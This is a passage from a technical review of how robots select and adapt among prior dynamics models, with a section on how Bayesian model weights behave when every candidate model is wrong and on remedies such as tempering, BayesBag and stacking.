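3. It adjusts both by gradient descent, *θ* ← *θ* − *α*∇*L* and *h* ← *h* − *β*∇*L*, where *L* is the average negative log-likelihood of the same data, each gradient is with respect to the quantity being changed, and *α* and *β* are step sizes.
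4. It simulates many random action sequences with the adjusted model and takes the first action of the best one, then replans at the next step.

The main physical test used a four-legged robot with a faulty orientation sensor, a blocked leg or both. The robot had to reach a goal 2.5 m away within 80 steps, or about two and a half minutes. Each condition had ten runs. The comparison methods were a network with one meta-learned starting point for all situations and a network that learned from scratch.

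| Fault | FAMLE | One starting point | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation off by 30° | 100%, 63 s | 40%, 120 s | 0% |
| Blocked leg | 100%, 84 s | 40%, 152 s | 0% |
| Both | 100%, 81 s | 40%, 155 s | 0% |

Without the time limit, a robot learning from scratch might have reached the goal eventually. But the comparison with a single starting point is a fair test of choosing among several, because both networks trained on the same simulated situations. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a single starting point cannot be close to situations as different as a broken leg and rocky ground.

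They also tested FAMLE on a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. They first trained an ordinary dynamics model on the simulator's default weight and friction. With this model, the simulated robot walked forward immediately, but the real one didn't move, and the attempt failed because its motors exceeded their electrical current limits. This is a small case of misselection, since the robot had only one model and relied on it completely.

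FAMLE used data from simulations with three levels of friction and three body weights. After one minute of real data (60 transitions), the robot walked up to 4.8 m. It walked 1.6 m after 90 seconds of data with a single meta-learned starting point, and 0.3 m after 130 seconds when it learned from scratch. These results show that choosing and adapting together can compensate for a poor simulator. Kaushik and colleagues did not test the selected embedding without the gradient steps, so it is unclear whether choosing alone would have been enough.

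### How far outside the training situations did the tests go?

Many of these tests deliberately left out the prior that matched the test exactly. This makes them more realistic, but how much more depends on what remained. The closest alternatives were often very close:

| Test | What the priors covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MLEI: simulated stairs, 5 cm high and 20 cm deep | Flat ground; stairs 4 cm high and 50 cm deep; stairs 7.5 cm high and 25 cm deep | Better than the flat-ground prior |
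| MLEI: simulated robot with two shortened legs | Intact robot; any one leg missing | No better than the intact-robot prior |
| MLEI: real robot with a shortened rear leg | Intact robot; any one leg missing | Better than the intact-robot prior |
| APROL: simulated leg damage and low friction | 57 other combinations of damage and friction | About as good as a very close prior |
| FAMLE: real robot with a blocked leg and a sensor fault | Simulated blocked joints and sensor faults, separately | Reached the goal in every run |

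A shortened leg is arguably halfway between an intact leg and a missing one, and the stairs missing from the priors were between the other two in height and steepness. FAMLE's double fault was a new combination of familiar faults. Only MLEI's tests of a damaged robot on stairs involved a type of fault or terrain that was absent from the priors, because all the maps came from an intact robot. MLEI still helped there, and Pautrat and colleagues suggest that a cautious gait made for harder stairs may suit a damaged robot.

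The physical tests went further in another respect, because no simulator matched the real robot. This makes the Minitaur result more impressive than its small number of training situations suggests. The simulators also were not precisely tuned to the hardware, which is a separate way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality.

Kaushik and colleagues say that APROL may do no better than a single repertoire if none of its repertoires is close to the real situation. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) similarly says that methods that adapt a controller directly often depend on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation from before the damage. A robot that builds a new model of itself can handle larger changes but needs more data.

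### Combining models for assembly work

The alternative to picking one prior is to combine several, as MLEMTRL does. Tanaka, Yonetani and colleagues, in *TRANS-AM*, applied this idea to inserting a peg into a hole with a soft-wristed robot arm. When the peg touches the hole, a small change in the hole's angle changes how the arm responds to the same command. The method predicts the next state as

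**w**₁ ⊙ *g*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + **w***ₖ* ⊙ *gₖ*(*s*, *a*) + **w**₀ ⊙ *g*₀(*s*, *a*),

where *g*₁ to *gₖ* are source models for other hole angles and *g*₀ is a new network that learns what they get wrong. The symbol ⊙ means that each state variable has its own weight. The weights can be negative and need not add up to one, so the combination can represent targets outside the range of the sources, which MLEMTRL's averages cannot.

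In simulation with two source models, the robot succeeded at least once within 20 attempts in 89% of sessions. Without the new correction network, this fell to 64%. With the network but a plain average instead of learned weights, it was 87%, though success came later on average. So the learned weights mainly helped the robot succeed sooner, while the correction network mattered more for whether it succeeded at all. When Tanaka and colleagues chose a target angle far outside the range of the sources' angles, the correction network received much more weight than either source.

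The test on a real arm was easier in this respect, because the target angle of 0° was midway between the sources at −10° and 10°. All five sessions that used both source models succeeded by the fifteenth attempt. Of the five sessions that learned from scratch, three had succeeded by then and four by the twentieth. The average first success came at attempt 7.2 with the sources and 9.25 without them. Five whole numbers cannot average 9.25, so the second figure evidently leaves out the session that never succeeded and understates the benefit of the sources. The size of that benefit is still very uncertain, because there were only five sessions of each kind and their results varied widely.

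### Updating the weights many times a second

More recent work often drops the idea that each model in the collection belongs to a particular place. Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025), in *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time*, train a set of neural networks as basis functions, which are building blocks that add up to a dynamics model. For a ground robot, the model is

rate of change of the state = *α*₁*g*₁(state, command) + … + *αₖgₖ*(state, command).

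The networks stay fixed after training, and only the weights *α* change from one terrain to another. The robot updates them after every measurement by recursive least squares:

new *α* = old *α* + gain × (observed change − predicted change).

The gain is large when the weights are uncertain and shrinks as evidence builds up. A forgetting factor can reduce the influence of old measurements. The update takes little computation because it needs no gradient descent and the work per update doesn't grow with the amount of past data.

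In a simulator, the weights started at zero, so the model initially predicted that no command would move the robot. On ice, the model took about five seconds, or 50 measurements, to become roughly as accurate as a version fitted beforehand to a batch of data from the same terrain. A vehicle travelling at 5 m/s would cover 25 m in that time. In an example run from pavement onto ice, the robot avoided the obstacles, while a robot using a meta-learned model that adapted by gradient steps hit them.

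Ward and colleagues describe training terrains ranging from pavement to ice, yet they call the icy test terrain unseen. They also tested a small wheeled robot at an ice rink, with a patch of turf laid on the ice. The training data for this test included 19 minutes on ice and 16 on turf, so neither surface was new. The adaptive model predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the competing models, but this made no clear difference to the driving. The robot kept control with the other models too, because its planner could tolerate their errors at moderate speed.

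Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARCADE* that methods that interpolate among fixed pretrained models generalise poorly to conditions those models don't cover. Their method learns a set of features offline, then uses Bayes' rule to update a linear model of those features. When the data suggest a sudden change, it gives older observations less weight. It tracked a flight path more accurately than the competing methods on a real quadrotor that dropped its payload mid-flight. But its features are also fixed after training, so it can't represent every new condition either.

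### RoboAda: keeping "nothing has changed" as an option

Many robots in 2026 run large pretrained policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Retraining a policy for every worn joint or heavy object would be impractical. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy frozen and corrects the commands it sends. After each short chunk of actions, a model trained on the undamaged robot estimates which commands would normally have produced the observed motion. If the arm moved half as far as it should have, the model estimates a command half as large as the one sent.

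RoboAda then compares three hypotheses for each direction of movement:

- The robot has not changed.
- The robot multiplies each command by a constant and adds an offset.
- The response also depends on the state, as it does when the robot picks up something heavy.

It weights them by how well each predicted the new data before being fitted to them, which stops a flexible hypothesis from winning just by fitting noise. The running log-likelihood score of each hypothesis follows

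new score = 0.6 × old score + 0.25 × log-likelihood of the latest chunk,

and the weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. If one hypothesis gains the same amount of evidence in every chunk, its lead in log odds levels off at 0.25/(1 − 0.6) = 0.625 times that amount. Under Bayes' rule, the lead would grow with every chunk.

RoboAda's commands depend on all three hypotheses. Suppose half the weight is on the robot being unchanged and half is on it moving exactly half as far as commanded, with no uncertainty about that factor. RoboAda then multiplies the planned command by 1.2. It would make the full correction, doubling the command, only if all the weight were on the robot moving half as far.

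Zhang and colleagues tested five policies in simulation under eleven physical changes, including weak joints, delays and hidden loads. Average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9%. A comparison on one of these policies, Cosmos Policy, shows what the weighting contributed:

| Condition | No adaptation | Constant-and-offset hypothesis only | State-dependent hypothesis only | RoboAda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
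| Physical changes | 26.7% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| Random noise in the commands | 58.9% | 50.9% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| One sudden push | 44.0% | 48.7% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

When the robot had really changed, weighting the hypotheses worked no better than using one of the adaptive hypotheses alone. Weighting helped when there was no lasting change to learn, because a robot using a single adaptive hypothesis mistook noise for a change and corrected for it. A robot that must always pick one of its models of a changed world is not protected from this mistake.

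RoboAda could still lower a policy's success rate despite the weighting. With no physical change, it stayed within 4 points of the original policies' success rates. But when objects were 100 times heavier than normal, it lowered one policy's success rate on a group of tasks from 96% to 87%, even though it helped on average.

RoboAda fits its hypotheses to the robot's own data, so it doesn't need a source model of each possible fault. It still makes assumptions about the faults, because its settings came from training on artificial changes that multiplied commands by 0.25 to 1.6. The tests used factors within that range, 0.3 and 0.5. Friction and gravity errors designed by another group were a better test of generalisation, and average success on them rose from 36.3% to 65.1%. All of these results come from simulation.

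### Counting falls and damage

Most of these studies measured how fast or how often a robot succeeded, not what it broke or hit. MLEI's reward for the six-legged robot was the distance covered, so a gait that ended in a fall after 2 m could score as well as one that covered 2 m and left the robot standing. APROL's main measure was the time or number of movements needed to reach the goal. FAMLE's physical tests recorded arrivals, times and distances. FAMLE mentions the Minitaur's motor failure to explain why adaptation was necessary, but does not report how many such failures occurred with each method.

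Tanaka and colleagues penalised force in the reward and stopped an attempt when the robot was about to push too hard, but they do not report how often they stopped one. RoboAda's main results are success rates. The work on basis functions comes closest to measuring harm. An earlier paper, *Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* (Ward, Etter and colleagues, 2025), reports that its method led to fewer collisions in simulation than a dynamics model that did not adapt.

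Adaptation speed is an imperfect substitute for counts of unsafe events. A robot that adapts in one minute has less time to damage itself than one that needs ten, but it may also try riskier movements. Choosing promising gaits over likely failures, as MLEI does, could raise or lower the risk of damage, and distance alone can't show which. Evaluations of these methods still need to count unsafe events, as Shithil and Liu did in their USB experiment.

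## What happens to the weights when every model is wrong?

Posterior weights are calculated as if one of the models were true, which is almost never the case for a robot choosing among simulators. Statisticians have worked out what Bayes' rule does when every model is wrong. Most of their theorems concern very large datasets, but the same arithmetic shows what can happen within a few dozen observations.

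### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, dropped the usual assumption that the true process is among the candidates. As data accumulate, the posterior weight ends up on the model or models with the smallest KL divergence from the true process, even if that divergence is large.

Two models are enough to see why. Let *p* be the true probability of an observation, and let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that the two models give it. The observation changes the log odds in favour of model 1 by

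ln(*q*₁/*q*₂) = ln(*p*/*q*₂) − ln(*p*/*q*₁).

The two terms on the right, averaged over what really happens, are the models' KL divergences, *D*₂ and *D*₁. The log odds therefore grow by an average of *D*₂ − *D*₁ nats per observation. If model 1 is even slightly nearer the truth, its weight approaches 1. The log odds grow as fast, on average, when the divergences are 100 and 102 nats as when they are 0 and 2.

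Berk's result was for independent observations, but a robot's next state depends on its last one. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) proved a similar result for dependent data, under some technical conditions. A model's weight shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its divergence minus the smallest divergence among the available models. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended Berk's result to models with infinitely many parameters.

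In control engineering, Hassani, Pascoal and colleagues simulated an upright pendulum on a cart joined to a second cart by a spring of unknown stiffness, in *Multiple Model Adaptive Estimation for Open Loop Unstable Plants*. Their five models assumed stiffnesses of 0.632, 0.94, 1.27, 1.64 and 2.177 newtons per metre, and the real value was 1.05. Within about two seconds, or 2,000 measurements, the weight had settled on the 0.94 model. The paper calls this identifying the correct model, although none of the five assumed the real stiffness.

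### Why the weights cannot reject every model

Posterior weights only compare the models on the list with each other. If every model predicts badly, every likelihood is tiny, but Bayes' rule still rescales the weights to add up to one, so the weights don't show that all the models predicted badly.

The one exception is when every model gives zero probability to something that then happens, because rescaling the weights then means dividing zero by zero. A program would at least report an error. This failure never happens with models that have normally distributed noise, because they give some probability to every outcome.

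The weights alone cannot show that a robot should trust none of its models, because the rescaling removes the information needed to tell. That information is still in the raw log-likelihoods, and tests of absolute fit use it.

### Two floor models that are both wrong

The walking robot's carpet model predicts an average step of 0.6 m and its hard-floor model predicts 1.0 m, both with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If the real noise is also 0.2 m, each model's divergence is the squared error in its average step divided by 0.08:

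| Real average step | Carpet's divergence (nats) | Hard floor's divergence (nats) | Average change in log odds for hard floor, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 1.125 | 6.125 | −5.0 |
| 0.6 m (carpet) | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.8 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.82 m | 0.605 | 0.405 | +0.2 |
| 1.0 m (hard floor) | 2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| 1.2 m | 4.5 | 0.5 | +4.0 |

Suppose the robot walks onto deep sand, where its steps average 0.3 m. The carpet model predicts steps twice as long, yet it gains 5 nats per step over the hard-floor model, compared with 2 on real carpet. After three average steps, the odds in its favour are over 3 million to 1. The robot becomes confident in the carpet model faster on sand than on carpet because the hard-floor model is so much worse there.

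A more flexible model would help. The third model described earlier, in which the average step could be anything from 0 to 2 m, would be favored over the carpet model by about 4 to 1 after three steps averaging 0.3 m, and by about 6,000 to 1 after ten. But this works only because someone anticipated that the step length might be unfamiliar. The flexible model still assumes normal noise of 0.2 m, so it would also be wrong if the sand made the steps more erratic.

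On a floor where steps average 0.8 m, the two models are equally wrong. Each step moves the log odds by about 2 nats in one direction or the other, but the average change is zero. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, so chance alone determines which model they favor, and their standard deviation after *n* steps is 2√*n* nats. One model has over 99% of the weight when the log odds are more than 4.6 nats from zero. After 25 steps, the standard deviation is 10 nats, so this happens about 65% of the time. After 100 steps, it happens 82% of the time.

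With equal weights, the robot would have predicted an average step of 0.8 m, which is right. Averaging wrong models can help because, as Shalizi explains, the squared error of an averaged prediction equals the average squared error of the individual models minus the variance of their predictions. Here each model's squared error and the variance are both 0.04 m², so the averaged prediction has no error. Bayes' rule loses this benefit as it moves the weight onto one model.

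Exact ties are rare, but near ties behave similarly for a long time. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) gives a formula for near ties. The formula uses *η*, the better model's average lead in log odds divided by the standard deviation of that lead. In a large dataset, the better model has nearly all the weight with probability Φ(*η*), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *η*. Otherwise the worse model has nearly all of it. An exact tie gives *η* = 0 and a probability of one half. As more data arrive, a model's weight may also swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 indefinitely.

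If the real steps average 0.82 m, for example, the hard-floor model is slightly better and gains an average of 0.2 nats per step. After 25 steps its average lead is 5 nats, with a standard deviation of 10, so *η* is 0.5 and the carpet model is ahead in 31% of runs. In 17% of runs, the carpet model has over 99% of the weight. The chance of this stays above 1% until the robot has taken nearly 500 steps.

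### The good, the bad and the ugly

Biologists met this problem when they used Bayes' rule to work out how species are related. Their software often gave an evolutionary tree a probability of 100%, and sometimes gave conflicting trees near certainty when they changed the model or the choice of species. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, set out to explain this. They studied two models that are equally right or equally wrong, and found that the weights can do three things as the dataset grows:

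- In the "good" case, the weight settles at a sensible value such as one half. This happens when the models are identical or overlap. If a coin is fair, and one model allows any chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 while the other allows any chance from 0 to 1, the first model's weight settles at 5/6.
- In the "bad" case, the weight varies at random from dataset to dataset and can land anywhere between 0 and 1. This happens when the models are separate but make the same predictions once fitted. An example is a perfectly accurate balance and two models of it, one with an unknown positive bias and the other with an unknown negative bias.
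- In the "ugly" case, the weight goes to 0 in half of all datasets and to 1 in the other half. This happens when the models are equally wrong and make different predictions.

The bad case may do little harm, because the two fitted models lead to the same conclusion. If a robot had two adjustable simulators that had both converged on the same friction, it would plan the same way with either. The ugly case is more worrying, and the floor where steps average 0.8 m is an example of it.

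Yang and Zhu give the example of a fair coin and two equally wrong models, which put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. In 1,000 tosses, one model gets over 99% of the weight unless the number of heads is within five of 500. The count is that close to half in only 27% of datasets of this size, and in less than 1% of datasets of a million tosses.

They then change the first model's chance of heads to 0.42, which makes it less wrong than the other. In 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, the worse model still gets over 99% of the weight. The chance of this overconfidence exceeds 1% for every dataset size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

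Because its divergence from the truth is smaller, the 0.42 model gains an average of 0.0074 nats per toss, or 7.4 nats in 1,000 tosses, but the standard deviation of that total is 11.5 nats. If the models are instead wrong in the same direction, such as 0.4 and 0.42, the better one gains the same 7.4 nats on average, but the standard deviation is only 1.3 nats because the two models make nearly the same prediction for each toss. The better model then wins almost every time. The danger therefore comes from models that are about equally far from the truth but on opposite sides of it.

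The problem can occur even when the right answer is one of the options. In another simulation, Yang and Zhu included the true evolutionary tree among the candidates but used an oversimplified model of how DNA changes. A wrong tree got over 99% of the weight in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 DNA sites and in 16.6% of datasets with 10,000. A robot could be in the same position if one of its simulators modeled the floor correctly but all of them used the same faulty model of its motors.

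### What makes the weights overconfident?

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the causes in linear regression, where they could calculate exactly how much the log Bayes factor varies from one dataset to another. For two models that assume the same noise variance *σ*², the variance of the log Bayes factor is

*r* × ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖²/*σ*² + *r*² × *u*/2.

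Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ list the two models' best possible predictions for all the observations, and ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. The number *r* is the real noise variance divided by *σ*², and *u* measures the flexibility that the models do not share. A large variance means that a slightly different dataset could have given strong support to another model. The formula gives three causes of overconfidence:

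- The models make very different predictions.
- They are flexible in different ways.
- They understate the noise.

The first term gives the result already found for the floor models. Their predictions differ by 0.4 m at every step, so after *n* steps the variance is *n* × 0.4²/0.2² = 4*n* and the standard deviation is 2√*n*. The models have no free parameters, so the second term is zero.

Oelrich and colleagues also tested a well-known comparison in macroeconomics. The Smets–Wouters model, the starting point for many central banks' models, describes seven economic time series. Smets and Wouters had compared a base version with eight variants. One variant got 99% of the weight, but they continued with the base version, which got 1%. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 artificial datasets, made by resampling blocks of the original data. In 35% of them, one model got over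 99% of the weight, but the winners included five different models.

The variants differed from the base version only in having a parameter fixed at a particular value. So models with similar settings can still be overconfident, perhaps because small differences in settings can matter a lot for some combinations of the seven series. A comparison of brain models gave a similar result. With the original data from 25 people, all the weight went to sound entering the speech network through one region, but some resampled datasets conclusively supported another region.

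### Are simulators a risky case?

Oelrich and colleagues agree with the common advice to choose models that cover the extremes of the range of possibilities, provided the models are packed densely enough. They warn that a few widely spaced models are very likely to give overconfident weights. An engineer who builds one simulator for ice, one for carpet and one for concrete has chosen widely spaced models.

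Two of the three causes apply to a small set of fixed simulators. The simulators make different predictions, which is the reason for having several. They also tend to understate the noise, because they leave out things that vary on a real robot. The remaining cause, unshared flexibility, does not apply to simulators with fixed settings, but it could apply to separate neural-network models that each adapt to the robot's data. The formula was derived for linear regression, so it is only a guide to what complicated simulators would do.

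Wide spacing between the floor models helps when one of them is exactly right. Doubling the distance between them then doubles the random variation in the log odds but quadruples the average evidence per step, so the robot identifies the floor sooner. If the real floor is halfway between the models, doubling the distance still doubles the random variation, but the average evidence per step is zero at any distance. A few distinct simulators are therefore a good choice when the target environment is almost the same as one of them, but a poor choice when it lies between them.

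Adding models between the existing ones would reduce the risk. On the floor where the two models tie, the robot would settle on a third that predicted steps of 0.8 m. Mixing the models' parameters would also work there, but neither approach would help much on the sand.

### Understated noise and correlated steps

Suppose the floor is hard, but the steps vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 m while both models assume 0.2 m. The log odds still gain 2 nats per step on average, but their standard deviation per step rises from 2 to 4. After three steps, the carpet model has over 95% of the weight in about 10% of runs, compared with 0.5% when the real noise was 0.2 m.

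Understating the noise exaggerates the evidence but doesn't change which model is ahead. If both models assumed the correct 0.4 m, every change in the log odds would be a quarter as large. The carpet model would be ahead just as often, but it would have over 95% of the weight in only 0.5% of runs after three steps. With the understated noise, a robot that acts only when it is 95% sure would act on weak evidence.

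Correlated errors have a similar effect. The floor models assume that each step's error is independent, but a worn patch of floor or a weak battery can shorten many steps in a row. Suppose the floor is hard, the noise level is correct and the errors of successive steps have a correlation of 0.8. After 25 steps, the carpet model has over 99% of the weight in about 2% of runs. If the errors were independent, this would happen about once in 40 million runs. On the floor where steps average 0.8 m, one model has over 99% of the weight after 25 steps in 87% of runs with the same correlation, compared with 65% with independent errors.

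Taking more measurements per second can make this worse. If a robot measures its speed 100 times during one slip and treats the measurements as independent, it counts the slip 100 times.

Correlation doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. Yang and Zhu doubted that dependence between DNA sites could account for the extreme probabilities of evolutionary trees, because the problem is worse in the parts of the genome where sites probably evolve more independently. Their coin tosses were fully independent and still produced overconfident weights.

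### The nearest model can change with the robot's behaviour

Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, define the divergence as an average over the situations the agent visits:

Σ *m*(*s*, *a*) × *D*(*s*, *a*),

where *m*(*s*, *a*) is how often the agent takes action *a* in state *s* in the long run, and *D*(*s*, *a*) is the model's KL divergence for that state and action. A change of policy changes *m* and can therefore change which model is nearest. Hassani and colleagues likewise found that the distance between their pendulum models depends on the controller in use. If a single model is exactly right everywhere, none of this matters, because its divergence is zero whatever the agent does.

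When every model is wrong, the weights may never settle. Suppose the hard-floor model recommends long strides and the carpet model recommends short ones. On a dusty floor, long strides slip and cover as little ground as they would on carpet, while short strides grip as they would on a hard floor. Whichever model has more weight, the strides it recommends produce evidence for the other, so the robot keeps switching. According to Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, economists have known since 1991 that actions can cycle forever in this way. A more general theorem in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) allows for this by defining the nearest models in terms of how often the agent has taken each action so far.

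An agent's behaviour can also bias what it learns. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an investor believes that shocks to her productivity and to her own needs are independent, but they tend to occur together. Because she invests more when productivity is low, she underestimates how productive her investments are and invests too little, and more data of the same kind would not correct her estimate.

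Several combinations of a simulator's settings may fit the data equally well, and Berk's theorem does not determine which one the agent will come to believe. Jin shows that, with continuous settings, Bayes' rule favours explanations that need fewer exact coincidences. In Jin's example, a worker's poor results could mean that she has no ability, whatever her circumstances are, or that bad circumstances exactly cancel out the ability she has. Both explanations fit perfectly, but she comes to believe the first. Similarly, a robot whose wheels hardly move it might conclude that its motor is dead when the motor and the floor are both partly responsible.

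### The case for trusting the nearest model

One defence of Bayes' rule is that the less wrong model eventually gets most of the weight. This is true of both the coin and the floor where steps average 0.82 m. A robot that takes thousands of steps a day in one building could wait for the evidence to build up, but it must act in the meantime and can't tell from the weights whether they are reliable yet.

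Yang and Zhu mention another defence, that Bayes' rule worked correctly and the extreme weights are the user's fault for leaving out the true model. The logic is fair, but they reply that such sensitivity to the choice of models is still undesirable.

A better defence is that the nearest model may be near enough. Shalizi proved that in the long run, the L1 distance between the agent's predictions and the true probabilities is at most 2√*D*, where *D* is the smallest divergence among the models. If the robot's steps on a real floor average 1.05 m, the hard-floor model has a divergence of 0.03 nats, and the bound is 0.35. On the sand, the carpet model's divergence of 1.125 gives a bound of 2.1, which guarantees nothing because L1 distance cannot exceed 2. The bound is therefore useful only to someone who already has reason to think one of the models is close.

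Models can also predict well together when none of them is true. Shalizi gives the example of a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. None of his candidate models can represent this rule, yet their combined predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow. An agent using them would still wrongly believe that a single 1 can appear between two 0s. Similarly, a robot could predict the floor very well and still believe that an impossible kind of fall might happen.

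Engineers can also arrange for the nearest model to be good enough. In *Stability Analysis of Robust Multiple Model Adaptive Control*, Hassani, Hespanha and colleagues divide the range of values that an unknown parameter could take into regions and design one controller for each. For every value in its region, a controller must achieve at least a certain percentage, chosen by the designer, of the best performance possible if the parameter were known. They then place one model in each region so that neighbouring models are equally near the truth when the true value lies on the border between their regions. The controller for the nearest model therefore always works, even though the model itself is wrong. They prove that the system remains stable and eventually reaches the intended performance if the parameter stays constant.

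This guarantee depends on knowing the range in advance and on designing the models and controllers together. A robot that brings models from earlier sites has neither advantage. Its models describe whatever conditions those sites happened to have, and each plan was made for its own site rather than for a range of similar conditions.

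## Can the weights be made less overconfident?

Statisticians have proposed several changes to Bayes' rule for when every model may be wrong. Some reduce the effect of the evidence on the weights, some test how much the weights depend on the particular data collected, and some replace the likelihood with another measure of fit. A robot with a fixed list of models could use any of them, but they differ in how much data they need.

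### A regression that misleads Bayes' rule

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a failure worse than overconfidence, in which most of the weight went to models far from the best one available. They compared linear models with up to 50 input variables. The best model used only four. Every model assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but only half of the observations were noisy. In the other half, every input and the output were exactly zero.

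Although the zero points lie exactly where the best model predicts, Bayes' rule moved the weight to models with more and more variables as data accumulated. Over the first 100 observations, its squared prediction error was about three times the best model's. It eventually recovered, but took longer when the models could have up to 100 variables. When the noise really was equal everywhere, Bayes' rule did very well.

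This happens because Bayes' rule scores the combined prediction of all the models, which can behave unlike any one of them. The combination of many complicated models predicted very little noise at zero and more elsewhere, which no single model could do. Its gain in likelihood on the zero points outweighed its poor predictions on the other half. After about 90 observations, its log likelihood was more than 30 nats higher than that of the best single model. If one of the models had been true, the probability of such a lead would have been below e⁻³⁰.

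A robot that stands still half the time would collect somewhat similar data, because its motion is perfectly predictable while it is parked. But Grünwald and van Ommen chose their data to cause trouble, and they say further study is needed to find out whether real data do the same. The effect was smaller when the easy points were only close to zero.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power *τ* between 0 and 1, which is known as tempering:

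new weight ∝ prior weight × likelihood^*τ*.

Setting the power *τ* to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 ignores the data. For models without free parameters, tempering multiplies the evidence in nats by *τ*. With *τ* = 1, five average steps on a hard floor give the hard-floor model a lead of 10 nats over the carpet model. If the robot started with equal weights, the hard-floor model then has 99.995% of the weight. Setting *τ* to 0.2 reduces the lead to 2 nats and the weight to 88%.

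Multiplying every log-likelihood by the same positive number cannot change their order, so the hard-floor model still ranks first. If it were the wrong model, tempering would make the robot less sure of it but would not select a better one. If the prior weights are unequal, tempering can change the ranking, because it weakens the evidence but not the prior. A robot that arrived 95% sure of carpet would still put 72% of its weight on carpet after those five steps, whereas Bayes' rule would have made it confident in hard floor.

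Tempering can also change the ranking of models with free parameters, because it applies to the likelihood at each parameter setting before the averaging that gives the marginal likelihood. This is how it could help in the regression problem.

Somebody still has to choose the power. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries a range of powers and picks the one that minimises

Σ E[−ln P(observation *i* | *θ*)],

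where *θ* is a model, including its parameter values, drawn at random using the tempered weights from the observations before *i*. This is a sequential prediction error. The average is taken outside the logarithm, so a combination gets no credit for predicting better than its members. Choosing the power by the combination's own likelihood failed, because it kept the power close to 1.

In the regression with the zero points, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as it did when the models were correct. No method could be expected to do better, since half the observations carry little information. When the models were correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than Bayes' rule. In one example with 100 observations, it chose a power of about 0.4.

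SafeBayes helps an agent find a good model among many flexible ones, but it would not make the weights on two fixed models, such as those in the floor example, less overconfident. If the two floor models are equally wrong, a model drawn at random according to the weights has the same expected error whatever the weights are, so the method has no basis for choosing a power. If the hard-floor model is slightly better, the expected error is lowest when the weights favour it most strongly, which on average means a power of 1.

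*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews other ways to set the power. Some match the spread of estimates across resampled data, and others aim for intervals that contain the right value as often as they should. But a single power generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. An engineer can sometimes choose the power from knowledge of the sensors. If a robot counts one slip 100 times, a power of 0.01 roughly undoes the repetition.

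### Averaging over resampled data

Huggins and Miller recommend a method called BayesBag, which checks how much the weights would change if the data had been slightly different. It draws *M* observations at random from the original *N*, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It computes the ordinary posterior weights for this new dataset, repeats the process *B* times and averages:

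bagged weight of a model = (1/*B*) Σ (its posterior weight on resample *b*).

About 100 resamples are usually enough. Resampling takes a lot of computation if each resample requires refitting a complicated model, but a robot with fixed source models only has to add up stored log-likelihoods.

When two models are equally wrong and the dataset is large, the bagged weights are less extreme than those from Bayes' rule. With resamples as large as the original dataset, the bagged weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With much smaller resamples, it is close to one half. For an original dataset of size *N*, Huggins and Miller suggest a resample size of *M* = *N*^0.95 as a default, and *N*^0.75 when the models are badly wrong and data are plentiful.

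BayesBag makes a large improvement when one model is slightly better. Huggins and Miller's large-sample formula suggests that, after 25 steps on the floor where steps average 0.82 m, BayesBag would cut the worse model's chance of getting over 99% of the weight from 17% to about 0.2%.

Another test of BayesBag used whale DNA and five models of how genetic sequences evolve. Under Bayes' rule, the evolutionary trees favoured by the simplest model had almost no overlap with those favoured by the others. With BayesBag, the trees overlapped for every pair of models, typically by 30% to 50%. The drawback is that BayesBag's conclusions are somewhat more cautious than they need to be when one of the models is right.

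The theory covers only independent observations. Huggins and Miller suggest resampling blocks of consecutive observations for time series, but leave the theory for that to future work. A robot that resampled single steps would treat consecutive short steps on a worn patch of floor as independent evidence, just as Bayes' rule does.

### Choosing weights by predictive score

Stacking, the method that Yao and colleagues recommend, chooses weights by how well the combination predicts left-out observations:

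maximise Σ ln [Σ *wₖ* Pₖ(observation *i* | all the other observations)], with every *wₖ* ≥ 0 and Σ *wₖ* = 1.

The inner sum runs over the models and the outer sum over the observations. Source models with no free parameters aren't fitted to the observations, so leaving one out doesn't change them. Stacking then has the same objective as MLEMTRL in problems with finitely many states and actions.

On the floor where steps average 0.8 m, stacking gives the two models equal weights once it has enough data. The combined prediction then scores 0.13 nats per step worse than the true distribution, while either model alone scores 0.5 worse. The remaining loss occurs because the combination overstates the variation in step length. Yoo (2018) notes in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that linear combinations of models cannot reproduce a true distribution that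 is not itself such a combination.

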